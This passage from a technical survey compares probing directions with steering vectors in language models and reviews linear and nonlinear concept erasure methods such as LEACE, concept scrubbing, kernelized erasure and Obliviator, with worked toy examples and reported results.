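Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product that reflects how a model uses its activations. Their theory applies after the last layer, where the only remaining step is to multiply the activation by the final matrix. This matrix contains one vector for each word, and a word's score is the dot product of its vector with the activation.

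Suppose the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference for "woman" and "man", and call this direction g. Then g works as a probe for gender, since the model's log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to g·h. It may even be better than a trained probe. If French texts in the training data were disproportionately about men, a trained probe could learn to use signs of French as evidence that a text is about a man, while g would not.

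But g can be a poor steering vector because adding it may also change the scores for other concepts. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the direction for gender is (1, 0) and the direction for French as opposed to English is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both scores by 1, while adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the French score unchanged. The steering vector tilts away from the probe here to avoid side effects, which is a different reason from the one on the tilted clouds, where the probe tilts away from δ to cancel noise.

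Park and colleagues define a concept's steering vector by this requirement. It must make the concept more likely without affecting any concept that can vary independently of it. They call an inner product causal if it makes the probing directions of all such independent concepts perpendicular. If the matrix M defines a causal inner product, then Mg is the steering vector for the concept with probing direction g. In the example,

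$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

makes the two probing directions perpendicular, and it turns (1, 0) into (1, −1).

To estimate M for a real model, the researchers assume that knowing the value of one concept for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary doesn't help predict the value of an independent concept. For example, knowing whether a word is French should help little in predicting whether it refers to a woman. This assumption narrows M down but leaves one free number per dimension. The researchers set these numbers by convention, which makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

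Their experiments with LLaMA-2 found that independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so this test is weak evidence for any particular M. The theory also does not cover most steering, because steering usually happens in the middle layers, where many nonlinear steps follow.

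### Detecting equally well, steering differently

The best probe and the best steering vector can differ in theory, and *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether they do in practice. It covers 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples written by language models, half of which contained the concept. To test steering, the researchers had the edited model answer ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

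In tests by Wu and colleagues, the difference in means and a trained linear probe detected concepts almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. But the difference in means scored 0.239 for steering, and the probe only 0.098. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength separately for each method and concept, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain the gap. Both steering scores are low compared with the 0.894 achieved by asking the model in the prompt to include the concept.

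They also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to express each activation as a sum of a few directions. When they picked a direction for each concept from its existing text description, the average AUROC was 0.695. When they instead picked the direction with the best AUROC on the training examples, the average rose to 0.917, but the steering score did not improve, going from 0.165 to 0.157.

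### The directions between probe and δ

A comparison of two vectors can't show whether something between them would work better. If each vector has its own best strength, one may also win partly because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker designed their experiment to deal with both problems. They tested a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\delta$$

where Σ is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w is close to the discriminant direction, and as λ grows, w turns towards δ. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate within a class. On the tilted clouds τ is 1, so λ = τ gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.45), halfway between the two in its second coordinate, and λ = 10τ gives one proportional to (1, −0.08), which is almost δ.

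They edited LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, they used questions with true and false answers and measured how much steering increased the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift in log-odds from eight negative words towards eight positive ones.

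To make the comparison fair, they held side effects equal across directions. They steered the model on 200 neutral sentences and measured how far its next-word predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then compared the directions, each at the strength that produced the same small divergence.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near the discriminant end, at λ between τ and 3τ, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.98. Steering was strongest much closer to δ, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. δ itself had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89.

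For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of δ's steering effect, and no direction in the family did clearly better than δ. For sentiment, the best probe had 99–111% of δ's effect, and a direction between the probe and δ steered better than either. When the researchers chose that direction using one half of the test data, it had 27–56% more effect than δ on the other half.

A simple model explains much of this. It assumes that only the part of a push that points along δ changes the network's behaviour. Directions at the probe end have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, so less than half of a push along them counts. The limit on side effects allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as one along δ, which is too little to compensate. The predicted curves correlate with the measured ones at 0.91 or more in every case. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, though, the intermediate directions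 steered better than predicted, so some of the push perpendicular to δ must have helped too.

Gemma gives the clearest example of the separation between detection and steering. Its δ for truthfulness has an AUROC of 0.60, barely above guessing, yet it steered almost as well as the best direction in the family. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of δ that helps neither detection nor steering. This component makes δ a worse probe because it adds noise to every score. It does little harm in a steering vector because the network is insensitive to it, and adding it barely changes the target behaviour or the neutral sentences.

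### Matching the texts

For sentiment, the probe's input included up to 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompt contained an instruction that was missing from the probe's input. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts. The table shows steering effects relative to δ, so 1 means as strong as δ.

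| Concept | Model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
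| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the advantage of an intermediate direction for sentiment disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also became a much weaker steering vector. This does not mean that the best sentiment probe did too, because that probe lay closer to δ, at 32τ in LLaMA. The strongest steering direction still lay beyond the best probe in all six combinations.

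Gemma's truthfulness result changed in the opposite way. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ was among the best probes and also steered better than δ, mainly because δ became weaker. Removing the instruction cut δ's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, so the ratios of 1.30 and 1.87 have a small denominator. Even so, a researcher would have done better to steer with the probe in this case.

The separation also held across layers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original experiment at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of fourteen. In 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering directions lay closer to δ than the best probes did, though the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where δ did not steer at all. The 60 results are far from independent because they come from only three models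 and two concepts. How well δ steered also depended on the layer. At layer 20 of Qwen, a direction at 10τ moved the truthfulness measure by 0.30, compared with 0.13 for δ.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

If probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, they should also need different methods of transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker tested this by fitting an affine map from each model's activations to those of every other model, using only neutral text. They transferred a steering vector from model A to model B by multiplying it by the matrix of the A-to-B map. For a probe, they used the transposed matrix of the B-to-A map, because a probe made for A can score an activation from B only after that activation is mapped into A's coordinates.

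When Gemma's δ was transferred to LLaMA and Qwen with the rule for steering vectors, it had 62–81% of the effect of those models' own δ, compared with −13% to 7% under the rule for probes. Probes transferred into Gemma with the wrong rule also lost nearly all their accuracy.

With the correct rules, probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's AUROC above 0.5, and δ kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The probe retained the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that ways of detecting a concept are more similar across models than ways of changing it. AUROC can't exceed 1, which hides losses in very good probes. When the separation between the classes was measured in standard deviations instead, probes kept 65–79% and retained the larger share in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than neutral text, which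 may account for part of the loss in steering.

### When one vector does both jobs

The best probe is not always a bad steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker also studied the concept of whether a model can correctly answer a factual question. They steered towards "unknown" and counted how many uncertain wrong answers turned into "I don't know". In Qwen, the share that changed was 28 percentage points with the probe and 30 with δ, and in Gemma it was 18 with both. δ had a clear lead only in LLaMA, with 44 against 32 for the probe.

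*AXBENCH* includes a method called ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector for both detection and steering. During training, the vector's detection score determines how strongly the same vector is added to the activations, and training adjusts the vector to make text containing the concept more likely. ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as δ and the trained probe, with an AUROC of 0.938, and its steering score of 0.543 was more than twice that of δ. Very different directions can therefore detect a concept almost equally well, so it is possible to choose one that also steers well.

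This doesn't contradict the proof that δ has the best worst case, because that proof assumes that nobody knows how the network uses its activations. ReFT-r1 gets some of this information by sending gradients back through the network. But training through the network isn't enough by itself for good steering. Wu and colleagues also trained a steering vector to make the desired text more likely, without the detection step. It scored 0.026 for steering, the lowest of all the methods they tested, even though its AUROC for detection was 0.912.

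## Does linear erasure stop nonlinear probes?

Linear erasure does not stop nonlinear probes in general, and the four clusters show why. The concept is present there when the two coordinates have the same sign, and the points are linearly guarded without any edit. But a neural network with only two hidden units reads the concept without error. It uses a common operation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

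$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) = |x_1+x_2|$$

The result is 2 at both points with the concept and 0 at both points without it. How much this matters in practice depends on what uses the activations after the edit.

### Classifiers trained on erased activations

People often erase gender from text representations before training another classifier on them, for example to predict a person's profession, in the hope that its predictions will not depend on gender. Ravfogel and colleagues studied whether such predictions can still reveal the erased concept when the classifier is log-linear, meaning that it computes one linear score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. They found that the answer depends on the number of classes.

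With two classes, the classifier predicts 1 if a linear score of the activation is positive and 0 otherwise. Someone who sees only this prediction can guess that the concept is present only when the prediction is 1, guess that it is present only when the prediction is 0, or always make the same guess. The first two strategies are linear rules applied to the original activation, and the third is a constant guess. So if no linear rule applied to the activation does better than a constant guess, the prediction can't help either.

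This theorem assumes that the activations are guarded against thresholded probes, which output one of two fixed probabilities depending on which side of a boundary the activation falls. Equal class means do not guarantee this, as the rule "present if the coordinates sum to more than 1" showed on the four clusters. A two-class classifier that used this boundary would leak 0.31 bits about the concept, out of a possible 1.

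A companion result uses accuracy instead. Suppose half of all examples have the concept and no linear classifier detects it with accuracy above 50% plus a margin ε. Then any two-class linear classifier gives positive predictions at rates that differ by at most 2ε between examples with and without the concept. If the rates differed by more, that classifier could be used to detect the concept with accuracy above 50% plus ε. The four clusters reach the 2ε limit. Their ε is 25 percentage points, and the rule above is positive for half of the examples with the concept and none without it, a difference of 50 percentage points.

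With more classes, the predicted label can reveal the concept completely. For example, a linear classifier can have the four scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂. At (1, 1) the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the first class wins, and a different class wins at each of the other three points. The predicted label therefore identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept. A second linear classifier that receives only this label can recover the concept perfectly.

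The four scores are linear functions of the activation, so a linear probe cannot extract the concept from them. The concept becomes linearly readable when the classifier picks the highest score, a nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the earlier argument that a language model's final layer cannot recover an erased concept because the layer is linear does not account for what happens to the scores afterwards.

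They also tested the leak on BERT's representations of short biographies, after removing gender with an older linear method. They trained pairs of classifiers together, so that the first would choose labels from which the second could predict gender. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered almost all the information about gender. But nobody would choose such labels by accident, and when they trained two-class classifiers to tell professions apart, the predictions leaked much less.

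### Why processing can make a concept easier to read

The four-class leak is consistent with the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that no computation on an activation can increase its mutual information with the concept. Linear erasure does not aim to remove mutual information, and in the four clusters the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the four-class classifier runs. The classifier increases the V-information available to linear probes from 0 to 1 bit.

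A processing step cannot help a restricted class of probes if the step followed by any probe in the class is always equivalent to some probe in the class. Affine maps satisfy this condition for linear probes. Taking a two-class decision satisfies it for thresholded probes, and the two-class theorem depends on this. Picking the largest of four scores and applying a layer of ReLU units both fail the condition for linear probes.

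### How information returns in later layers

Deep networks consist largely of such nonlinear steps, and a small example shows how one can restore an erased concept. Suppose an activation contains two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The concept is present when b = 1. An earlier layer has also computed ReLU(a + b), which for these values equals (1 + a + b + ab)/2. The activation therefore contains the product ab as well as b itself. LEACE removes everything that is linear in b:

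$$\left(a,\; b,\; \tfrac{1+a+b+ab}{2}\right) \;\to\; \left(a,\; 0,\; \tfrac{1+a+ab}{2}\right)$$

The numbers a and ab can still be recovered from the result. Plotting them against each other gives the four clusters, because the concept is present exactly when a and ab have the same sign. The two ReLU units from the start of this section are enough for the next layer to make the concept linear again.

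Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show that every ReLU layer leaves a trace of this general kind. They also looked for such a trace in DINOv2, an image model, while training it to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In their training pictures, landbirds always appeared against land and waterbirds against water. They used LEACE at layer 9 to remove the background concept.

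At that layer, a probe along the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44, a newly trained linear probe had 0.59, and a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, both linear probes could detect the background again. LEACE had given the two backgrounds the same average activation, but their activations still varied around that average in different directions.

This shows that the background survived in a nonlinear form. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove later layers recovered the background by computing a product, as in the toy example. The model's weights were also changing throughout, so the network could have adapted to the eraser.

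A transformer can also recover an erased concept from other token positions. If a researcher erases gender only at the last token of a biography, the activations at "she" and "her" still contain it, and the next attention layer can copy it back to the last token. A proof that probes cannot recover gender from the last token's edited activation does not rule this out, however broad the class of probes it covers.

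### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing tries to prevent this recovery by applying LEACE to every token at every layer. The procedure, from *LEACE*, is as follows:

1. Run a large sample of text up to the first layer and fit an eraser to the activations there.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited activations to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to what arrives, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

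Belrose and colleagues had first erased part of speech from BERT at a single layer. This affected BERT's predictions only mildly at layers before the eighth and most at layer 11. They concluded that the concept's causal effect is concentrated in layer 11. But the same pattern could appear if later layers restored what an early edit had removed, since they have little opportunity to do so after an edit at layer 11.

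They then scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured each model's loss when predicting text, in bits per byte (lower is better). In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing the same number of random directions from every layer, as a control, left it at 0.69. In LLaMA-30B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 1.96.

The control makes it unlikely that the damage comes only from losing a few dimensions. But the results for Pythia, another family of models, suggest that scrubbing removes more than part of speech. Pythia-6.9B's score rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 expected from a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing one kind of grammatical information should not make a language model worse than that predictor. Some of the damage probably comes from giving layers activations unlike any they received in training.

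The choice of eraser also affects the estimate. Scrubbing LLaMA-7B with a method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, nearly twice the loss with LEACE. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) notes that an imprecise eraser makes it impossible to tell whether a drop in performance comes from losing the concept or from losing something else.

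Even when applied at every layer, linear erasure guarantees only that linear probes can't extract information about a token's own part of speech from that token's activation. The activation of "the" can still indicate that a noun probably follows.

### How much nonlinear probes recover

The broadest recent measurements come from He and colleagues. They applied LEACE to four frozen image models' representations of celebrity photographs and tried to predict attributes such as whether a person has high cheekbones. The study covers 85 pairs of attributes, each with one attribute to erase and one that the representation should still predict.

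A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On photographs of new people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The image models could not adapt to the erasure, so the nonlinear traces must have existed before it. Erasers designed for nonlinear probes can do better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports gender accuracy within about three percentage points of always guessing the more common gender.

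Even against linear probes, the guarantee can be weak on new data. In two tests in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), new linear probes still had balanced accuracies of 0.663 and 0.730 after LEACE, where 0.5 is chance. Removing a random direction instead left the accuracies at 0.893 and 0.927. LEACE made the concept harder to read, but neither result is close to full erasure.

### Leakage once another variable is known

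Even a linear probe can also recover an erased concept when the person using it knows a related fact. He et al. study this with chest X-rays. A hospital might want to share image representations that help diagnose a collapsed lung without revealing which patients have a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition.

Suppose half of the patients have a collapsed lung. Among them 80% have a tube, compared with 20% of the other patients. A score of 1 for every collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else would average 0.8 among patients with a tube and 0.2 among those without, so it would break linear guardedness. One way to repair it is to subtract 0.6 from the score of every patient with a tube:

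| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1 | 0.4 |
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −0.6 |

After the edit, patients with and without a tube both have an average score of 0.2, because the edit added a difference within each diagnosis that cancels the difference between diagnoses. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can therefore tell from the score whether that patient has a tube.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the diagnosis and the tube are correlated, no representation can be linearly guarded both overall and within each diagnosis and still let a linear probe detect a collapsed lung. In the toy example, the edit also makes diagnosis harder, because patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube now score 0.4 instead of 1, which is closer to the scores of healthy patients.

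The same happened on 19,237 real X-rays. LEACE cut the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The AUROC of a neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

The next table shows how well probes could detect the tube. In the last two rows, the probe also receives the diagnosis, and the AUROC compares only patients with the same diagnosis.

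| Information available | Probe | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Better of linear and neural network | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Representation and diagnosis | Better of linear and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Representation and diagnosis | Linear | 0.822 | 0.606 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. Someone who checked privacy by comparing this number with 0.804 would conclude that the erased representation reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis, but the 0.771 shows that it reveals more.

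Most of this leak is nonlinear. Some of the linear probe's 0.606 comes from applying an eraser to patients it was not fitted on. When the researchers fitted LEACE to the representations they then probed, the linear probe reached only 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. A variant of LEACE that erases the tube within each diagnosis lowered these figures to 0.502 and 0.483. On new patients, though, the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.767, almost the same as with ordinary LEACE.

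Hiding the concept from every possible probe would not solve the problem either, because an activation can be independent of a concept and still reveal it completely to someone who knows one more variable. In the Othello network, for example, you can't tell a disc's colour from whether it belongs to the player about to move unless you also know whose turn it is.

### Does the network itself read the concept linearly?

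Researchers who use linear erasure to study what a network does without a concept can reply that only the network's own way of reading the concept matters, so it is irrelevant whether an outside probe can still recover it. *LEACE* makes this argument, noting that interpretability researchers have found many features in linear subspaces, so nonlinear methods may be unnecessary.

The paper also states that if no probe in a class can predict a concept (guardedness), the network cannot use the concept either, provided that the class is expressive enough compared with the network. Linear probes do not meet this condition for most layers of a deep network. The defence therefore needs evidence that a particular network does not use the nonlinear traces that remain.

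Besides the damage from scrubbing part of speech, such evidence comes from Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on two tasks, translating English into Japanese and converting sentences into logical formulas, and found subnetworks in it that handled one kind of unfamiliar sentence structure with over 90% accuracy. They then used concept scrubbing to remove either phrase structure or the grammatical links between words. Accuracy fell almost to zero for both concepts on both tasks, except when they removed grammatical links in the translation task.

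If those subnetworks could use a nonlinear copy of the syntax, they should have kept more of their accuracy. The results support the defence, though scrubbing may also have damaged other things. An edit that left behaviour unchanged would be harder to interpret, because the network might not need the concept or might be using a form of it that LEACE does not remove.

The defence is much weaker for networks that keep learning after the edit. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues left open whether training could get around linear erasure by encoding a concept nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues found that it can. They trained a small network on a task where the best possible accuracy was 0.806 with one feature and 0.652 without it, refitting a linear eraser for that feature at regular intervals.

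Refitting the eraser at least every ten training steps left linear probes barely able to detect the feature. Yet the network's accuracy immediately after a new erasure was still 0.80, so it must have been using the feature. Removing the nonlinear layer above the eraser reduced accuracy to 0.50, although a neural-network probe could still detect the feature well. The network therefore needed a nonlinear layer to use the nonlinear trace of the feature.

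They report only one run of this experiment, but it helps explain why frozen networks might behave differently. The nonlinear trace was already strong after the first erasure, before the network had adapted. Training strengthened the trace, and the layer above learned to use it. This learning takes time, and *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) likewise found that LEACE reliably makes features harder to learn. A frozen network cannot learn a new way to use the trace, but it may have learned one during its original training.

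## What would hide a concept from every probe?

No linear probe can detect a concept if the average activation is the same with and without it, and the same argument extends to more flexible probes. Suppose a probe computes a fixed list of features φ(h) from the activation h and then takes a weighted sum of them. This is a linear probe on φ(h), so probes of this kind can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average of φ(h) is the same with and without the concept. Equal averages of richer features hide the concept from more probes, and for some choices of φ, they hide it from every possible probe.

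### From equal means to equal distributions

For quadratic probes, the features are the coordinates and the products of pairs of coordinates. The two classes have equal averages of these features when they have the same mean and the same covariance matrix. The four clusters have equal class means but different covariances, because the product of the coordinates averages +1 with the concept and −1 without it. If both classes are Gaussian, equal means and covariances make their distributions identical, so no probe can detect the concept.

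Two classes can have the same mean and covariance and still be distinguishable. Suppose the data points are the eight corners of a cube, where each coordinate is 1 or −1, and the concept is present when the product of the three coordinates is +1. Both classes have mean zero, and every product of two different coordinates averages zero in both. Quadratic probes therefore fail, but a cubic probe detects the concept perfectly. With k coordinates instead of three, every polynomial probe of degree below k fails, so matching averages up to a fixed degree does not, in general, hide a concept from every probe.

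In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham compared edits that match the means of two classes with edits that also match their covariances, using activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B on toxic and non-toxic prompts. Newly trained probes told the classes apart with 86.8% accuracy before any edit, 99.2% after matching means, and 71.3% after also matching covariances. The rise to 99.2% probably comes from moving only one of the classes, which leaves traces of the label, as Oracle LEACE does. Matching covariances helped a great deal, but accuracy was still above the 50% expected from guessing.

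### Measuring every kind of dependence at once

A kernel makes it possible to use infinitely many features without listing them. It is a similarity function k(h, h′) that equals the dot product of φ(h) and φ(h′) for some φ. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(h,h') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the bandwidth σ sets how close two activations must be to count as similar. This kernel is characteristic, which means that two distributions have the same average features only if they are identical. Equal averages then make the activation independent of the concept, and no function of the activation can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

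The squared distance between the two classes' average features is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD². It equals the sum of the average similarities within each class, minus twice the average similarity between the classes. For the four clusters, this gives (1 − e^(−2/σ²))², which is about 0.75 when σ = 1.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, extends this idea to concepts with any number of values. It takes the covariance of every feature of the activation with every feature ψ(Z) of the label, squares them all and adds them up:

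$$\mathrm{HSIC}(h,Z) = \Big\lVert\, \mathbb E\big[(\varphi(h)-\mathbb E\varphi(h))\otimes(\psi(Z)-\mathbb E\psi(Z))\big]\Big\rVert^2$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the table of products of each feature in one list with each feature in the other. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero exactly when the activation and the concept are independent. If the concept is coded as 0 or 1 and that label is its only feature, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² times MMD², where p is the share of examples with the concept.

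To estimate HSIC from n examples, a researcher computes two n-by-n tables of similarities, K for the activations and L for the labels. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KJLJ), \qquad J = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

where J subtracts averages and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The result is high when examples with similar activations also tend to share a label.

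A low HSIC is much weaker evidence that the concept is hidden than an HSIC of zero. Raising σ from 1 to 10 reduces the MMD² of the four clusters from 0.75 to 0.0004, although a quadratic probe still detects the concept perfectly. Shrinking all the points tenfold and keeping σ = 1 has the same effect. An eraser trained to lower HSIC could therefore do so by shrinking the activations without removing the concept, so practical methods rescale them first.

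### Why protection against one kernel does not carry over

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors with several kernels. They approximated each kernel's features with 1,024 numbers and found a projection that stopped a linear classifier from predicting gender from those features. They then trained a neural network to edit the original word vectors so that each edited vector's features were as close as possible to the projected ones.

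Before the edit, classifiers predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy, whichever kernel they used. After it, classifiers that used the same kernel as the eraser averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels. But a polynomial classifier with different settings from the eraser's still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% regardless of the eraser's kernel.

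A concept hidden from probes that use one kernel may still be detectable with another, because different kernels have different features. For example, the features of the kernel (h·h′)² are all products of two coordinates. Suppose an activation is a single number, 1 with the concept and −1 without it. The kernel's only feature is then the square of that number, which is always 1. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the kernel's features therefore can't detect the concept, although a linear probe on the number itself can.

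That does not explain why Gaussian kernels failed, since they are characteristic. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti argue in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) that the other reason is the order of the steps. Equal averages of φ(h′), the features of the edited activation h′, would guarantee independence, but kernelized erasure computes φ(h) first and then edits the result.

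The four clusters show the difference. Let the features be both coordinates and their product. Linear erasure in this feature space removes the product:

$$(x_1,\;x_2,\;x_1x_2)\;\to\;(x_1,\;x_2,\;0)$$

No linear probe on the new list can detect the concept, but a probe that multiplies the first two entries can, because those entries still form the four clusters. No activation has the new list as its features, because x₁x₂ is never zero here. A network that edits the activations themselves can therefore only produce features close to such a list. After edits of this kind, gender remained detectable even by a probe using the same kernel (69% for Gaussian kernels).

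### How much information can survive

An edit that replaces every activation with zero also hides the concept from every probe. The question is how much else an edit can keep. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, answer it for activations that take finitely many values and never occur both with and without the concept. If h′ is computed from h alone and is independent of Z, then

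$$I(h';h) = I(h';h,Z) = I(h';Z)+I(h';h\mid Z) = I(h';h\mid Z)\le H(h\mid Z)$$

Here I is mutual information, and H(h | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about the activation h once the concept Z is known. The first step holds because Z adds no information about h′ once h is known, and the third holds because I(h′; Z) is zero.

In the four clusters, the activation carries 2 bits and the limit is 1 bit. Keeping x₁ and setting x₂ to zero reaches this limit. This edit is a linear projection, and it hides the concept from every probe. LEACE leaves the same points unchanged because it only equalizes the class means, which are already equal here. Its restriction to affine edits is therefore not what prevents it from erasing the concept.

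An edit with no randomness can reach the limit only if every class has the same list of probabilities. It can then pair each activation in one class with an activation of equal probability in the other and send both to the same output. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the limit is out of reach when the lists differ. But a random edit can still reach it if it has enough possible outputs, as this example shows:

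| Activation | Concept | Probability within its class | Output of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Present | 1/2 | 1 |
| b | Present | 1/2 | 2 or 3, equally often |
| c | Absent | 3/4 | 1 two-thirds of the time, otherwise 2 |
| d | Absent | 1/4 | 3 |

Both classes produce the outputs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the output contains no information about the concept. But anyone who knows both the output and the concept can work out the original activation, so the edit removes as little information as possible.

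For unequal lists, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also use a random edit. They choose one output distribution, often that of an existing class, and map every class to it while losing little information. Erasure is exact if the distributions are known. For real data, such as 3,072-dimensional text embeddings, they had to estimate the distributions from samples, and the guarantee does not cover errors in those estimates.

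### Training an eraser to match distributions

Most nonlinear erasers train an edit to make a measure of dependence small, which avoids estimating distributions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents one such method, LEOPARD, which searches for the orthogonal projection that minimises MMD² between the projected classes, using a sum of five Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept.

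If MMD² reached zero, the class means would be equal too. In practice it does not reach zero, and strong linear traces of the concept can remain. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore added a cascaded version, which first applies an orthogonal projection derived from LEACE and then trains LEOPARD on the projected representations.

They tested these methods on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The activations came from BERT, with its weights unchanged. FaRM and KRaM are older erasers that train neural networks to spread out the activations of biographies with the same gender label.

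| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions | 58.8 | 53.4 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Always guessing the most common label | 53.5 | 33.5 |

With 150 dimensions, the cascaded projection hid gender about as well as KRaM and kept profession accuracy 14 points higher. But FaRM made gender hardest to learn by another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels with a probe's help. Transmission took 237 kilobits after FaRM and 192 after the 150-dimensional projection. On tweets labelled by dialect, LEOPARD did not beat the older methods.

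Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses neural networks and HSIC. If Y is the label for a useful task such as predicting profession, its basic aim is to minimise

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(h',Z) - \tau\,\mathrm{HSIC}(h',Y)$$

where τ sets the importance of the task. Further terms reward dependence on the original activation, and these have to do all the work when no task labels are available. The two aims conflict, so Obliviator approaches them gradually, repeating two steps:

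- It trains a small network for a few passes to reduce the objective.
- It finds smooth functions of that network's output that covary strongly with the task and the original activation but have no covariance with the concept. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

On unmodified BERT activations, Akbari and colleagues reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to nearly that of always guessing the more common gender. The best earlier method they tested left accuracy 8 points above that baseline. A single network trained on the objective without the repeated steps did not achieve full erasure, even with four hidden layers.

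### Removing only the concept

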